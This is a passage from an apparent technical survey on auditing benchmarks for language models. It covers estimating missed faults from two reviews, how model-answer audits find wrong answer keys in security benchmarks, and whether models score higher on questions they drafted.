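Experts miss some faults even when they review every question. The number missed can be estimated from two independent reviews of the same questions. Petersen devised this method in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrate into a Danish fjord (Webster and Kemp, 2012, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*). Software engineers have since used it to estimate how many bugs in a program remain undiscovered.

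Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40 faults, or 60%. If the second reviewer finds 60% of all faults, then the 30 faults on the second list are 60% of the total, and the total is 50. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ faults on the two lists and $m$ on both, the estimate is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{40\times 30}{24}=50.$$

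Together, the reviewers found $40+30-24=46$ different faults, so about four remain. If their lists were the same length but had only ten faults in common, the estimated total would be 120. The reviewers would have found 60 of these, and about 60 would remain.

These estimates are rough. With 24 shared faults, the usual 95% margin is about 5 either way, so between zero and nine faults may remain. With ten shared faults, the margin is about 45, so between 15 and 105 may remain. *BenchBench* (2026) shows that a small overlap gives an imprecise estimate. Two raters assessed 146 model-written questions and agreed on 97.3% of them, but they found only five fatal flaws in total, only one of which both raters found. Depending on how the other four were divided between the raters, the formula gives a total of five to nine flaws.

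The more serious problem is that reviewers tend to miss the same things. The formula assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the first one did. Suppose a benchmark has 100 faults. A careful reader could see 50 of them, but neither reviewer notices the other 50, which come from outdated guidelines that both learned in training. The first reviewer finds 80% of the visible faults and the second finds 60%, independently of each other. Their lists contain 40 and 30 faults, with 24 in common, as before. The formula again gives an estimate of about four remaining faults, but 54 remain.

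If the two reviewers share blind spots, the estimated number of faults will be too low because both will miss the same ones. The estimate also tends to be too low when some faults are easier to find than others, since both reviewers find the easy ones and the overlap between their lists grows. The reviewers should therefore have different backgrounds and must not discuss the questions before finishing. Giving one of them the source and the other only the question would also help find more faults, but each would then tend to find faults the other can't see, which shrinks the overlap and can make the estimate too high.

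False alarms also push the estimate up. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the two-list method to references in a computer-checked proof, describes a parallel in ecology. When a laboratory misreads an animal's genetic sample, it records a nonexistent animal, or "ghost", that is never caught again, and this inflates the population estimate. A sound question that one reviewer wrongly rejects has the same effect. If five faults on each list in the first example were unshared false alarms, removing them would leave 35 and 25 entries and lower the estimated total from 50 to about 36.

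Two annotators reviewed each of 159 questions in DRBENCHER. Both rejected 18 of the questions, and only one annotator rejected another 38. If each annotator made half of those 38 rejections, the formula estimates that 76 questions were faulty, or 48%. But the first author's final verdicts put the rate for the whole benchmark at only 24%. The double-reviewed questions may have been worse than average, but many of the 38 unshared rejections were probably false alarms. A third person should therefore confirm each fault before anyone uses the formula.

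To use the two-list estimate, benchmark authors would need to record who found which fault, and few report doing so. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers ways to estimate the fault rate and the inspectors' detection rates from only the number of faults each inspector found, though the results would probably be less precise. CSEBenchmark's procedure wouldn't allow the two-list estimate, because the senior expert saw only questions on which an annotator had already disagreed with the answer key.

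Planting faults is another way to measure what reviewers miss. *CyberMaskQA* planted errors in some questions, answers and explanations to test whether a validator model would object or agree. Benchmark developers could test human reviewers the same way. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted wrong keys, they probably miss about a quarter of similar faults. The estimate doesn't extend to other kinds of fault, because a random wrong letter is much easier to spot than a key that was correct ten years ago. Planted faults can also expose a blind spot that reviewers share, but only if they include that kind of error.

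### Matching the threshold to the size of the benchmark

Fewer faults are always better, but below some level, chance affects the scores more than the remaining faults do. The tested models got about half of CyberSOCEval's 588 threat-report questions right, so the 95% margin from sampling error alone is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{588}}\approx 4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This treats the questions as independent. If results on the same report had a correlation of 0.1, as assumed earlier, the margin would be about 6 points. Deason and colleagues show 95% intervals based on the normal approximation but don't describe any adjustment for questions that share a report.

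Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, because only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If these make up 30% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{0.3/588}$, or 2.3 points, and the benchmark would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a little over 6 points. The missing appendix on statistical power should have given such a figure. Without it, readers can't easily tell whether the benchmark can reliably detect "moderate differences", as its authors intended, particularly when all the scores lie within 10 points of each other.

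Wrong keys can shift a model's score by up to their share of the benchmark. If 1% of the 588 questions had wrong keys, the possible shift would be much smaller than the sampling error, and new questions from new reports might improve the benchmark more than another round of review. At 5%, the possible shift would exceed the 4-point margin. The balance changes as benchmarks grow, because sampling error shrinks and the fault rate does not:

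| Benchmark | Questions | Sampling margin at a score of 50% | Margin as a number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval, threat reports | 588 | ±4.0 points | 24 |
| CTIBench, multiple-choice | 2,500 | ±2.0 points | 49 |
| CSEBenchmark | 11,050 | ±0.9 points | 103 |
| RedSage-Bench, multiple-choice | 30,000 | ±0.6 points | 170 |

A 2% threshold may be strict enough for CyberSOCEval but too lax for RedSage-Bench, where it would allow 600 faulty questions. GPT-4o's score on CyberMetric's 10,000 questions has a sampling margin of only about 0.6 points, so correcting the estimated 2–3% of questions that are faulty would improve the score's accuracy more than adding new questions.

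## Wrong answer keys found after release

A fault that gets past review stays in a benchmark until someone checks the published questions. In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues did this for eight security benchmarks as part of a wider audit, mostly of scoring programs. The eight benchmarks contain 48,662 questions, too many for a small team to read, so Berriche and colleagues used ten language models' answers to choose which answer keys to check.

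### How the audit worked

The ten models range from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to specialised security models small enough to run on a single graphics card. The search for wrong keys had three steps:

1. Flag: a program looks at the models that gave a readable answer to a question. If at least half of them chose the same answer and it isn't the key, the question gets a flag.
2. Check: GPT-5.4 searches authoritative sources and decides whether the key or the models' answer is right. Reference systems such as CVE and ATT&CK, government bodies and internet standards take precedence over software makers' own notices. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the verdict is "uncertain".
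3. Human validation: two people independently judge 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions, chosen to cover all four possible verdicts.

The first step flagged 1,140 questions, or 2.3%. GPT-5.4 checked 998 of them:

| Verdict | Questions | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Key correct, models wrong | 653 | 65.4% |
| Key wrong, models correct | 238 | 23.8% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |

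The audit's headline figure of 238 wrong keys leaves out the 16 cases where both were wrong. The key was wrong in those cases too, so the total is 254.

The two annotators confirmed 46 of the 50 decisions. GPT-5.4 was wrong in two of the others, and the cited evidence could not settle the remaining two. This is a good result for an automated checker, but the 92% rate may not hold for all 998 verdicts, because the sample was chosen to cover all four types of verdict rather than to match how often each occurs. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce software vulnerabilities, shows how much such sampling can affect an error rate. Its reviewers rechecked 90 of the audit's 1,400 labels without seeing the original answers, and deliberately included many that reported a problem. They changed two labels, or 2.2%, but the estimated error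 rate fell to 0.85% after weighting each group by its real size. In both cases, the audit had reported a problem that didn't exist.

The most useful number for the security audit would be the share of "key wrong" verdicts that people confirmed, which the total of 46 out of 50 doesn't show.

GPT-5.4, which judged the flagged questions, was also one of the ten models whose answers produced the flags, so it had sometimes already given one of the answers in dispute. It upheld the key in 65% of cases, so it didn't always agree with the majority. But it may have originally chosen the key in many of those cases. Comparing its verdicts with its earlier answers would show whether it tended to favor them.

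### What the 23.8% measures

The 23.8% applies only to the flagged questions that GPT-5.4 checked. It can't be generalized to the eight benchmarks as a whole, because wrong keys tend to cause the disagreement that gets questions flagged.

Image recognition is one of the few fields where researchers can measure this effect, because people have relabelled all 50,000 photographs in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images where 66 classifiers all disagreed with the original label, 61% of the labels were wrong.

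A simple formula connects the two figures. Let $f$ be the share of wrong keys in the whole set, $c$ the share of those wrong keys that the flags catch, and $s$ the share of all questions that get a flag. The share of wrong keys among the flagged questions is then

$$p=\frac{f\,c}{s}.$$

In ImageNet, 11.1% of labels are wrong. Among the 3.8% of images that every classifier missed, 61% have wrong labels, more than five times the overall rate, but these images account for only about 21% of all the wrong labels.

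The security audit provides $p$ and $s$ but not $c$. If the 142 unchecked flags resemble the checked ones, $p$ is 25.5% (counting the cases where both answers were wrong) and $s$ is 2.3%. The overall share of wrong keys is then about 0.6% divided by $c$:

| Share of wrong keys that the flags caught | Implied share of wrong keys in all eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All | 0.6% |
| Half | 1.2% |
| One fifth | 3.0% |

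If GPT-5.4's verdicts are mostly right, the 0.6% average is roughly a lower bound, but nobody knows how much higher the true figure is. The average is also a poor guide to any single benchmark, because RedSage-Bench alone supplies 62% of the questions.

### Why most flags were false alarms

In almost two thirds of the checked flags, the key was correct. One likely reason is that every model had an equal vote. A sound but hard question may be flagged because six weaker models choose the same distractor, even though the two strongest choose the key. Only 84 of the 1,140 flags were unanimous, and in 735, fewer than three quarters of the models agreed on the other answer. The rule also sets no fixed number of votes, so if only four models gave a readable answer to a question, two votes were enough to flag it.

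A better rule takes account of which models disagree with the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method from educational testing for this. They applied it to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, some on facts and mathematics and some on which of several replies is best. For each question, they model the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key as

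$$g+(u-g)\,\sigma\bigl(a(\theta-b)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models match the key with probability $g$ and the strongest with probability $u$. Land and Bikel fit the curve twice, once with $u=1$ and once with $u=0$. For a hard but sound question, $u=1$ fits better, because the best models eventually get it right. If $u=0$ fits better, models match the key less often as they become more capable, which suggests that the key is wrong.

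Of the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had a wrong key. Simply counting how many models disagreed with the key gave 73.5%, and counting only the ten best models gave 91.5%. Berriche and colleagues had only ten models in total, of very mixed strength, so some of their false alarms were probably avoidable. (Land and Bikel's percentages depend on GPT-5.4's summary of several strong models' judgements, not on human experts, so they may flatter a method that relies on model answers.)

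This method flagged 874 questions, and 81% of them, about 700, had a wrong key or no single best answer. The same was true of 3% of the around 18,000 unflagged questions, or roughly 550. By these figures, even this method missed around 40% of the faulty questions.

### One clear error and two disputed ones

The answer key for the IP packet question in RedSage-Bench is clearly wrong. The internet standard RFC 791 defines a packet's total length as header plus data, so a 20-byte header and a 32-byte payload make $20+32=52$ bytes. Most of the models chose 52, but the key is 60, so their correct answers were marked wrong. The options also include 84 bytes, the length of a default ping packet on Linux, which supports the earlier guess that the source text was about ping.

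The example from SecEval is less clear. Its question describes a web application that uses GET requests to change data. Browsers send GET requests when someone opens a link, and the web address contains the request's parameters. The question asks for the security implications and allows more than one correct option. The answer key is A and D, but most models chose all four options.

GPT-5.4's verdict was that the key omits at least one correct option. The evidence in its output was a warning by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, that such parameters end up in server logs and browser histories. But this supports option A, which the key already includes. Option B, one of the two that the key leaves out, is that GET requests can't have a body. The HTTP standard doesn't forbid a body, though it doesn't define a meaning for one. The key may well be incomplete, since changing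 data through GET requests causes other security problems. But the models' answer is also doubtful, and "both wrong" might have been the better verdict. A benchmark maintainer would have to recheck all four options to correct this key.

Keys copied from a database can be just as debatable, as a third case shows. In one CTIBench task, models give the CVSS severity rating of a vulnerability, and the answer key comes from the US National Vulnerability Database. The database record for CVE-2021-42141 contains two ratings. The database's own staff scored it 9.8, judging that an attacker could read data, alter data and crash the system. The cybersecurity agency CISA scored it 7.5, judging that an attacker could only crash the system. The key uses the first rating, but most models gave the second.

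GPT-5.4 agreed with the models because the vulnerability's description mentions only a crash. This is reasonable, but both ratings are official and the audit ranks both sources in its top tier, so the unresolved conflict should arguably have counted as "uncertain". The 238 confirmed errors therefore include some that anyone can verify, like the IP packet error, and some where one defensible answer replaced another. The audit doesn't report how many are of each kind.

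### Flags by benchmark

The flags are very unevenly distributed:

| Benchmark | Questions | Flags | Share flagged | Where the questions came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval | 2,189 | 216 | 9.9% | GPT-4 |
| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 795 | 9.8% | Mixed: 4,000 vulnerability questions from a database; a GPT model for most of the 500 mitigation scenarios |
| MMLU, computer security | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | People |
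| SECURE | 2,502 | 33 | 1.3% | GPT-4o |
| CTIBench | 4,610 | 37 | 0.8% | Mixed: a version of GPT-4 for nearly all of the 2,500 multiple-choice questions; databases and threat reports for the rest |
| SecBench | 661 | 4 | 0.6% | Mostly people |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,000 | 53 | 0.2% | Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B |
| CyberMetric | 500 | 0 | 0% | GPT-3.5, with answers verified by a panel |

*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), which assesses AI tools for police who respond to cyber incidents, says that AthenaBench draws its tasks from ATT&CK and the vulnerability database and relies on a GPT model for most of its attack scenarios. Jing and colleagues used GPT-4 to label SecBench's data, but took the questions from a contest and open sources.

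This table is not a reliable test of whether models write worse questions than people, because the result depends on whether RedSage-Bench is included. The four benchmarks that consist entirely of model-drafted questions (SecEval, SECURE, RedSage-Bench and the CyberMetric set) have 302 flags on 35,191 questions, or 0.9%. The two mostly human-written benchmarks have 6 flags on 761 questions, or 0.8%. Without RedSage-Bench, the rate for model-drafted questions is 4.8%, six times the rate for the mostly human-written benchmarks.

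Neither comparison works, for several reasons. First, flags aren't confirmed errors, and Berriche and colleagues don't break down the 238 confirmed errors by benchmark. They print one example for each benchmark that had any, and only five benchmarks have examples: RedSage-Bench, CTIBench, AthenaBench, SECURE and SecEval. This implies that none of the six flags on human-written questions led to a confirmed wrong key. But if each flag had the usual 24% chance of being right, six flags would produce no confirmed error about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that people write better keys.

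Some tasks also produce flags more easily than others. In SecEval, 927 of the 2,189 questions have several correct options, and models can disagree with the key by adding or leaving out a single letter. A CVSS rating consists of eight judgements, and a difference in any one counts as a mismatch. On a four-option question about a well-known fact, strong models are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer.

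The table also doesn't separate questions of different origins within a benchmark. AthenaBench has 70% of all flags, and about half of its questions take their answers from a vulnerability database. The flags could come mostly from those questions or mostly from the rest. A simple explanation is even less likely because CTIBench shares four task types with AthenaBench but has less than a tenth of its flag rate.

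SecEval's developers describe no human review, while graduate students in computer security checked every SECURE question that the audit covers. Their review may partly explain SECURE's lower flag rate, although SECURE also has simpler answer formats. The students still missed at least one apparent error, in a question stating that a database flaw in a student management system could let an attacker run code remotely. The key marks this as true, but the vulnerability record lists only limited effects on data and availability and doesn't mention running code.

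CyberMetric had no flags, which is encouraging because a panel of specialists had verified the answers in this 500-question set. But the set is also easy, with the ten models averaging 92% after Berriche and colleagues fixed the scoring problems, so there were few wrong answers that could have formed a majority.

### Wrong keys that get no flag

The program flags a question only when tested models choose an answer other than the key. If the generator model wrote a wrong key because of a widespread misconception, the tested models may make the same mistake. The benchmark then scores their wrong answers as correct, and the program doesn't flag the question. An outdated rule, such as changing passwords every 30 days, can cause the same problem.

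This problem is particularly serious for RedSage-Bench. A Llama model and a Qwen model drafted and filtered its questions, and six of the audit's ten models belong to the same families, four to Llama (Llama-3.3-70B and three security models) and two to Qwen. If all six repeat the generator's mistake, only GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma-4 and GPT-OSS could contradict the key. When all ten models give readable answers, four is fewer than the half required to flag the question. The six don't always agree with the key, as the IP packet question shows. Still, the benchmark's 0.2% flag rate could reflect accurate keys, the models' shared background or both, and it's impossible to tell which from the flags alone.

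Difficulty hides errors too. Suppose a key is wrong and each of ten models has an independent chance $q$ of finding the right answer. The question gets a flag if at least five of them do:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}q^k(1-q)^{10-k}.$$

This probability is 95% for an easy question with $q=0.7$ and 37% for a hard one with $q=0.4$. (The models could also trigger a flag by agreeing on a different wrong answer, and in practice their answers aren't independent.) This kind of audit is therefore more likely to miss a wrong key on a hard question, even though hard questions are the best at distinguishing strong models.

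The only way to find out how many errors the flags miss is to have people check a random sample of unflagged questions, preferably without seeing the answer keys.

### How other benchmarks compare

Several audits of benchmarks outside security have checked every item or a random sample. The highest error rate they found was in BIRD, which pairs questions about databases with human-written queries that retrieve the answers. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random questions by hand and found that 68 (34%) had wrong queries. BIRD's team had released a revised version in November 2025, after a review by five doctoral students and engineers from industry, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors.

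This doesn't mean that experts always miss most errors. Other audits of BIRD have reported error rates from 7% to over 50%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to different methods and definitions of an error. A query can be wrong in many ways, and auditors disagree about how literally to read the question. Estimates for ImageNet also vary, but less. Guo's 11.1% comes from one relabelling of the photographs, and an earlier relabelling gives 15.7%.

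The rate was lower in the audit for *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic language model. Its developers had three models check 15 sets of benchmark questions and removed the 5.3% that all three judged flawed. One discarded question offered three equally plausible options but accepted only one. Requiring all three models to agree reduces false alarms, but it also misses any flaw that one of them overlooks.

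*HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict what a fictional character would do, reports no faults. Three experts who hadn't worked on the benchmark answered 176 questions without seeing the key, two for each combination of character and stage of life. All three chose the key's answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert then approved the key for those 19, but seeing the key may have made it easier to accept. If the 176 questions were a simple random sample, this result would support a fault rate below about 1.7%.

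Some audits check only selected questions. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected 106 of the 1,082 questions (9.8%) in a benchmark on long documents. Zhang found them mainly by looking at questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. At least 9.8% of the benchmark therefore needed changes by Zhang's standards, but Zhang notes that the full share is unmeasured. Only 26 corrections replaced a plainly wrong answer, while others clarified an ambiguous question or completed an answer. In roughly 95 more cases, a capable system disagreed with the key but Zhang couldn't prove the key wrong. These cases are similar to the 91 uncertain verdicts in the security audit.

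| What the audit covered | Questions or images checked | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Random samples and whole sets** | | |
| BIRD, database queries | 200 at random | 34% |
| ImageNet, photographs | All 50,000 | 11.1% |
| UK public health questions | 800 at random | 5.5% |
| 15 sets of Arabic questions | All, by three models | 5.3% |
| **Selected because models disagreed with the key** | | |
| Seven preference and factual benchmarks | 874 flagged | 81%, including questions with no single best answer |
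| ImageNet | 1,892 that all 66 classifiers missed | 61% |
| Eight security benchmarks | 998 flagged | 23.8% |

People supplied the answers for BIRD and the labels for ImageNet, while a language model drafted the public health questions. Answers and labels from people can clearly have high fault rates. But the order of the three fault rates doesn't show that models do better, because writing a database query leaves more room for error than choosing a correct option from a page of guidance.

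Within the lower group, the security benchmarks have by far the smallest share of faulty questions. A rule that requires only five of ten models to agree lets through many more false alarms than one that requires 66 classifiers to fail. This difference alone could account for much of the gap, so the smaller share does not necessarily mean that the security benchmarks have better keys.

Automated audits can also find faults that careful human review missed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 defects that a model-based auditing tool found in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific programming tasks. The benchmark's authors confirmed the defects, some of which made a task impossible to solve. Running five models on 50 complex tasks cost under $15. Such tools could cheaply make the first pass over a security benchmark, but the questions they flag would not be a random sample.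 Checking a random sample would take more expert time. At CSEBenchmark's pace of 3.5 minutes per question, experts could review 200 random questions from each of the seven larger benchmarks in about 82 hours.

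## Does the benchmark favour the model that wrote it?

A language model may score higher than it deserves on questions that it or a closely related model drafted. This extra score is called self-bias. The drafting model may choose subjects on which it performs well, or word the questions in a way that it interprets easily. It may also put a mistake in the answer key and then earn a point by making the same mistake in the exam.

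### Why a reference set is needed

Suppose model A drafts a set of security questions and scores 60% on it, while the other models average 54%. A may simply be the best of them. To find out, all the models also take a reference set that A had no part in writing:

| | A's questions | Reference set | Gain on A's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Average of the other models | 54% | 50% | 4 points |

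The other models also did better on A's questions, so these were about 4 points easier. The rest of A's gain is its self-bias:

$$(60-50)-(54-50)=6 \text{ points}.$$

Without the reference set, it is easy to conclude wrongly that a benchmark does or doesn't favour the model that wrote it. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had four models each generate a benchmark and tested twelve models on all four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average on GPT-4o's benchmark, which the paper takes as a sign that generators don't systematically favour their own family. But GPT-4o could have gained six points from its own questions and still scored below Claude. *Play Favorites* (2025), which studies models that grade answers, warns of the opposite mistake. A model may give its own answers higher marks than its competitors' answers because its own are better.

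### Topics, wording and wrong keys

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, draft tests in mathematics and language understanding. Each model then took all the tests. The reference sets were two established benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. (The paper treats both as human-made, although MMLU-Pro contains model-written distractors.)

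To allow for differences in difficulty, they divide a model's score by the average score of a group of models on the same test. If $s$ is the model's score and $\bar s$ the group's average, self-bias is

$$\frac{s_{\text{own}}}{\bar s_{\text{own}}}-\frac{s_{\text{ref}}}{\bar s_{\text{ref}}}.$$

For model A in the example, this is $60/54-50/50\approx 0.11$. Yuan and colleagues found an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

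Some models did worse on model-drafted tests than their reference scores predicted. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B did so in both mathematics and language understanding, probably because it had been trained on the reference questions. This contamination would have raised its reference score and made its other scores look poor by comparison. A statistical test found signs of contamination in two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Contamination also makes the uncontaminated models look more biased than they are.

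This problem does not affect the averages, because the seven models that took the tests were also the comparison group. Their relative scores on the reference set must average exactly 1, however much contamination there was. The figure of 0.103 therefore means that the models scored on average about 10% above the group on mathematics tests they had written themselves. The figure could still be too high if the strongest models wrote the hardest tests, because a hard test can widen their relative lead.

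Yuan and colleagues also tried to measure where the bias comes from:

| Possible cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model rewords the reference questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | Another model rewords the model's questions and supplies the key | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | The model supplies its own key for the reference questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
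| All causes together | The model takes its own test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

People should have done the rewording and answering in the second row, but because of the workload, OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. The paper attributes 67% of self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answer keys. These percentages are shares of the three causes' effects added together, and in mathematics that sum is a third larger than the total self-bias. The causes must overlap, so the percentages are rough, but wrong answer keys are clearly the largest cause.

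This matters for security benchmarks because Yuan and colleagues' generators worked from a description of the task, without a source text that contained the answer. o3-mini marked about 12% of the generators' answer keys as wrong. In CSEBenchmark, where GPT-4-Turbo took its answers from a text, reviewers found and replaced wrong keys in 3.3% of the drafts. If the causes of self-bias are similar in security, expert review should remove much of it. The effects of wording and choice of questions would probably remain, since reviewers rarely have a reason to change either.

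To reduce self-bias, Yuan and colleagues had the generators merge their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and look at other models' answers before settling on an answer key. Together, these steps lowered self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.100 (the starting figure differs from the earlier one because this experiment used more reference models). Combining several generators' questions into one test lowered it to 0.022. Giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the combined test lowered it further to 0.014.

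Most of the improvement therefore came from mixing, which works largely by diluting each model's advantage. If three models each write a third of a test, each can have an advantage on only a third of the questions. The full procedure uses about 30% more tokens. It also raised the correlation with scores on the reference benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833 across three subjects and two ways of drafting.

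### Writing the test and judging the answers

Translation has no fixed answer key, so someone has to judge the results. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages that are rare in training data (Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo). All three models translated the texts into English, and each model graded the translations of the texts it had written. Averaged over the four languages, every model ranked its own translations first.

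Here, self-bias is the average rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two. First place is rank 1, so a negative number means that the model favours itself. Xu and colleagues also tested the two jobs separately, using an independent scoring program in one case and human-written texts in the other:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, program grades | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
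| People write the texts, model grades | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Model does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

They conclude that the two biases compound. For all three models, the bias was worse when the model both wrote the texts and did the grading than when it only wrote the texts. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, it was no worse than when the model only did the grading, though this comparison is loose because the texts differ.

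The other two models are also an imperfect reference. If Gemini and Claude both rank themselves first, they lower GPT-4.1's rank, and GPT-4.1 would then appear to favour itself even if it ranked all three fairly.

When a security test has a fixed answer key, a program compares letters and no model judges the answers, so only the first row of the table applies. Grading bias could arise with open-ended questions, such as the 240 in RedSage-Bench, if a model marks the answers.

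Even the first row may overstate the problem for security benchmarks in English. Xu and colleagues trace much of the bias to bad writing in languages that the models handle poorly. In 89 of its 400 Aymara and Bemba texts, Gemini repeated the same words over and over. One text contains dozens of copies of a single Aymara word, which Gemini translated fluently as part of the phrase "various other activities". The other models more often kept such repetition in their translations. When the models wrote the texts in English, for translation into Aymara and Bemba, the writing bias was close to zero (0.02 for Gemini, 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and −0.08 for Claude).

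For a second experiment, which used chatbot prompts, the paper describes self-bias in English as near zero. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's was −0.21, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba. The models both wrote the prompts and graded the answers, so the figure doesn't show whether GPT-4.1's bias came from its prompts or its grading.

To reduce writing bias, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 texts from each set of 200 that least resembled the model's other texts. All three models showed less bias on these than on the 50 most repetitive texts. GPT-4.1's bias was −0.20 instead of −0.30. Security benchmark developers could use the same filter, since they already compare drafts to remove duplicates.

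### Later studies find little bias on average

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) comes closest to a security test with reliable answer keys. Its 240 questions ask whether a version of a software package satisfies a stated requirement, such as "at least 2.0 but below 3". Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed 60 questions from the same prompt, and the other 60 came from official test suites. Chen and Liu discarded the models' answers, used two independently written programs to produce the keys, and kept a question only if the programs agreed.

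With the generators' answer keys set aside, no model had a significant advantage on its own questions. Gemini did significantly worse on its own, perhaps because the prompt asked for difficult questions and Gemini was good at writing ones it couldn't answer. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, at 10 points. But with 60 questions of its own and 180 others, the difference has a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 points, so the test could easily miss a self-bias of five or six points.

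Larger or newer comparisons give similar results. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports results on 560 questions from each of three generators. Qwen3.6-35B scored 21% on questions by its relative Qwen3.6-Max and about 25% on the rest, but the tested models in general also scored nearly 3 points lower on the Qwen questions. Adjusting for that difference leaves a disadvantage of about one point. The paper's own analysis, which corrects for difficulty more carefully, found no significant advantage for any family.

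*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar check with more recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each drafted 65 mathematics questions from research papers, and all three sets ranked the tested models in the same order. Gemini's questions were the hardest for some models, including Gemini. The consistent ranking is reassuring for anyone choosing a model, but it doesn't rule out self-bias, because a model can gain several points on its own questions without overtaking another.

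*IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) held the source material constant. Qwen-Plus, which had drafted this industrial engineering benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote questions from the same 100 texts. Qwen-Plus's questions did not measurably favour Qwen models (estimate −0.026, 95% interval −0.064 to 0.011).

Some apparent self-bias is just a difference in ability. In *MultivationBench* (2026), a benchmark on people's motives, models from the same families as the generators scored higher overall. But their lead was not unusually large on the tasks the generators had written, which suggests that they were better models.

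An average near zero can also hide large differences between models. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that use outside software, reports a mean advantage of only 0.5 points on tasks written by a model's own family. Two models gained more than 25 points, while two others lost more than 18. GLM-5.1, one of the two that gained, solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. Without its family's tasks, its overall score would fall from 50.3% to 46.4%, level with the model in third place. These differences aren't adjusted for task difficulty, so GLM's family may have written easier tasks, but the effect on the ranking would be the same.

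Human editing may help, but none of these studies measured self-bias on the same questions before and after it. *ProMQA* (2024) comes closest: one person verified questions from several generators, and no model appeared to score higher on its own questions. But the generators worked from text alone, while the tested models also had visual material, and this difference may have hidden a bias. *Beyond Benchmarks* used no human review and still found no change in the ranking, so a good result after review doesn't show that the review was responsible.

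### The security benchmarks' defences

Deason and colleagues drafted CyberSOCEval with Llama models and also tested Llama models on it, which they acknowledge could artificially raise Llama's scores. They tried to limit this effect with complex drafting pipelines and extensive expert editing, but they didn't measure it and still list it as a possible source of bias.

A complex pipeline is a weak safeguard against self-bias. In *SILENCER*, other generators reworded the questions and helped check the answer keys, but even this reduced the bias only a little. CyberSOCEval's generator models all belong to the Llama family, so extra steps may just increase Llama's influence on the benchmark.

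Expert editing is a better safeguard, at least against wrong answer keys. It would do less to correct bias in which facts the questions cover. If Llama overlooks a detail in a threat report, it can't write a question about that detail, and a related model that overlooks the same detail loses no points. The experts decide whether a question is sound, but a sound question can still favour Llama. Deason and colleagues don't report how many questions the experts changed. The tested models' scores on the threat reports lie within 10 points of each other, so a self-bias of six points could move a Llama model past several competitors.

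*SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on body movements in first-person video, has a stricter design, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed templates and rules derive the correct answers and distractors from existing annotations. AttackSeqBench also uses rules to choose distractors. *SOMA*'s developers also had Gemini and three other models attempt the questions without the video, and removed those that Gemini and at least one other model could answer. This should remove some questions that Gemini finds easy because it worded them. It might also overcorrect and put Gemini at a disadvantage, but only a measurement could show whether it does.

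For CSEBenchmark, Wang and colleagues go further than Deason and colleagues and deny that GPT-4-Turbo had an unfair advantage. They argue that it only summarised the supplied texts and didn't have them when it took the exam. As evidence, they cite the 500 questions that experts traced to the sources. But GPT-4-Turbo could still have had an advantage, because it chose which facts to ask about, worded the questions and invented the distractors. Tracing questions to the sources would not reveal whether the distractors were easier for GPT-4-Turbo to recognise as wrong than for other models.

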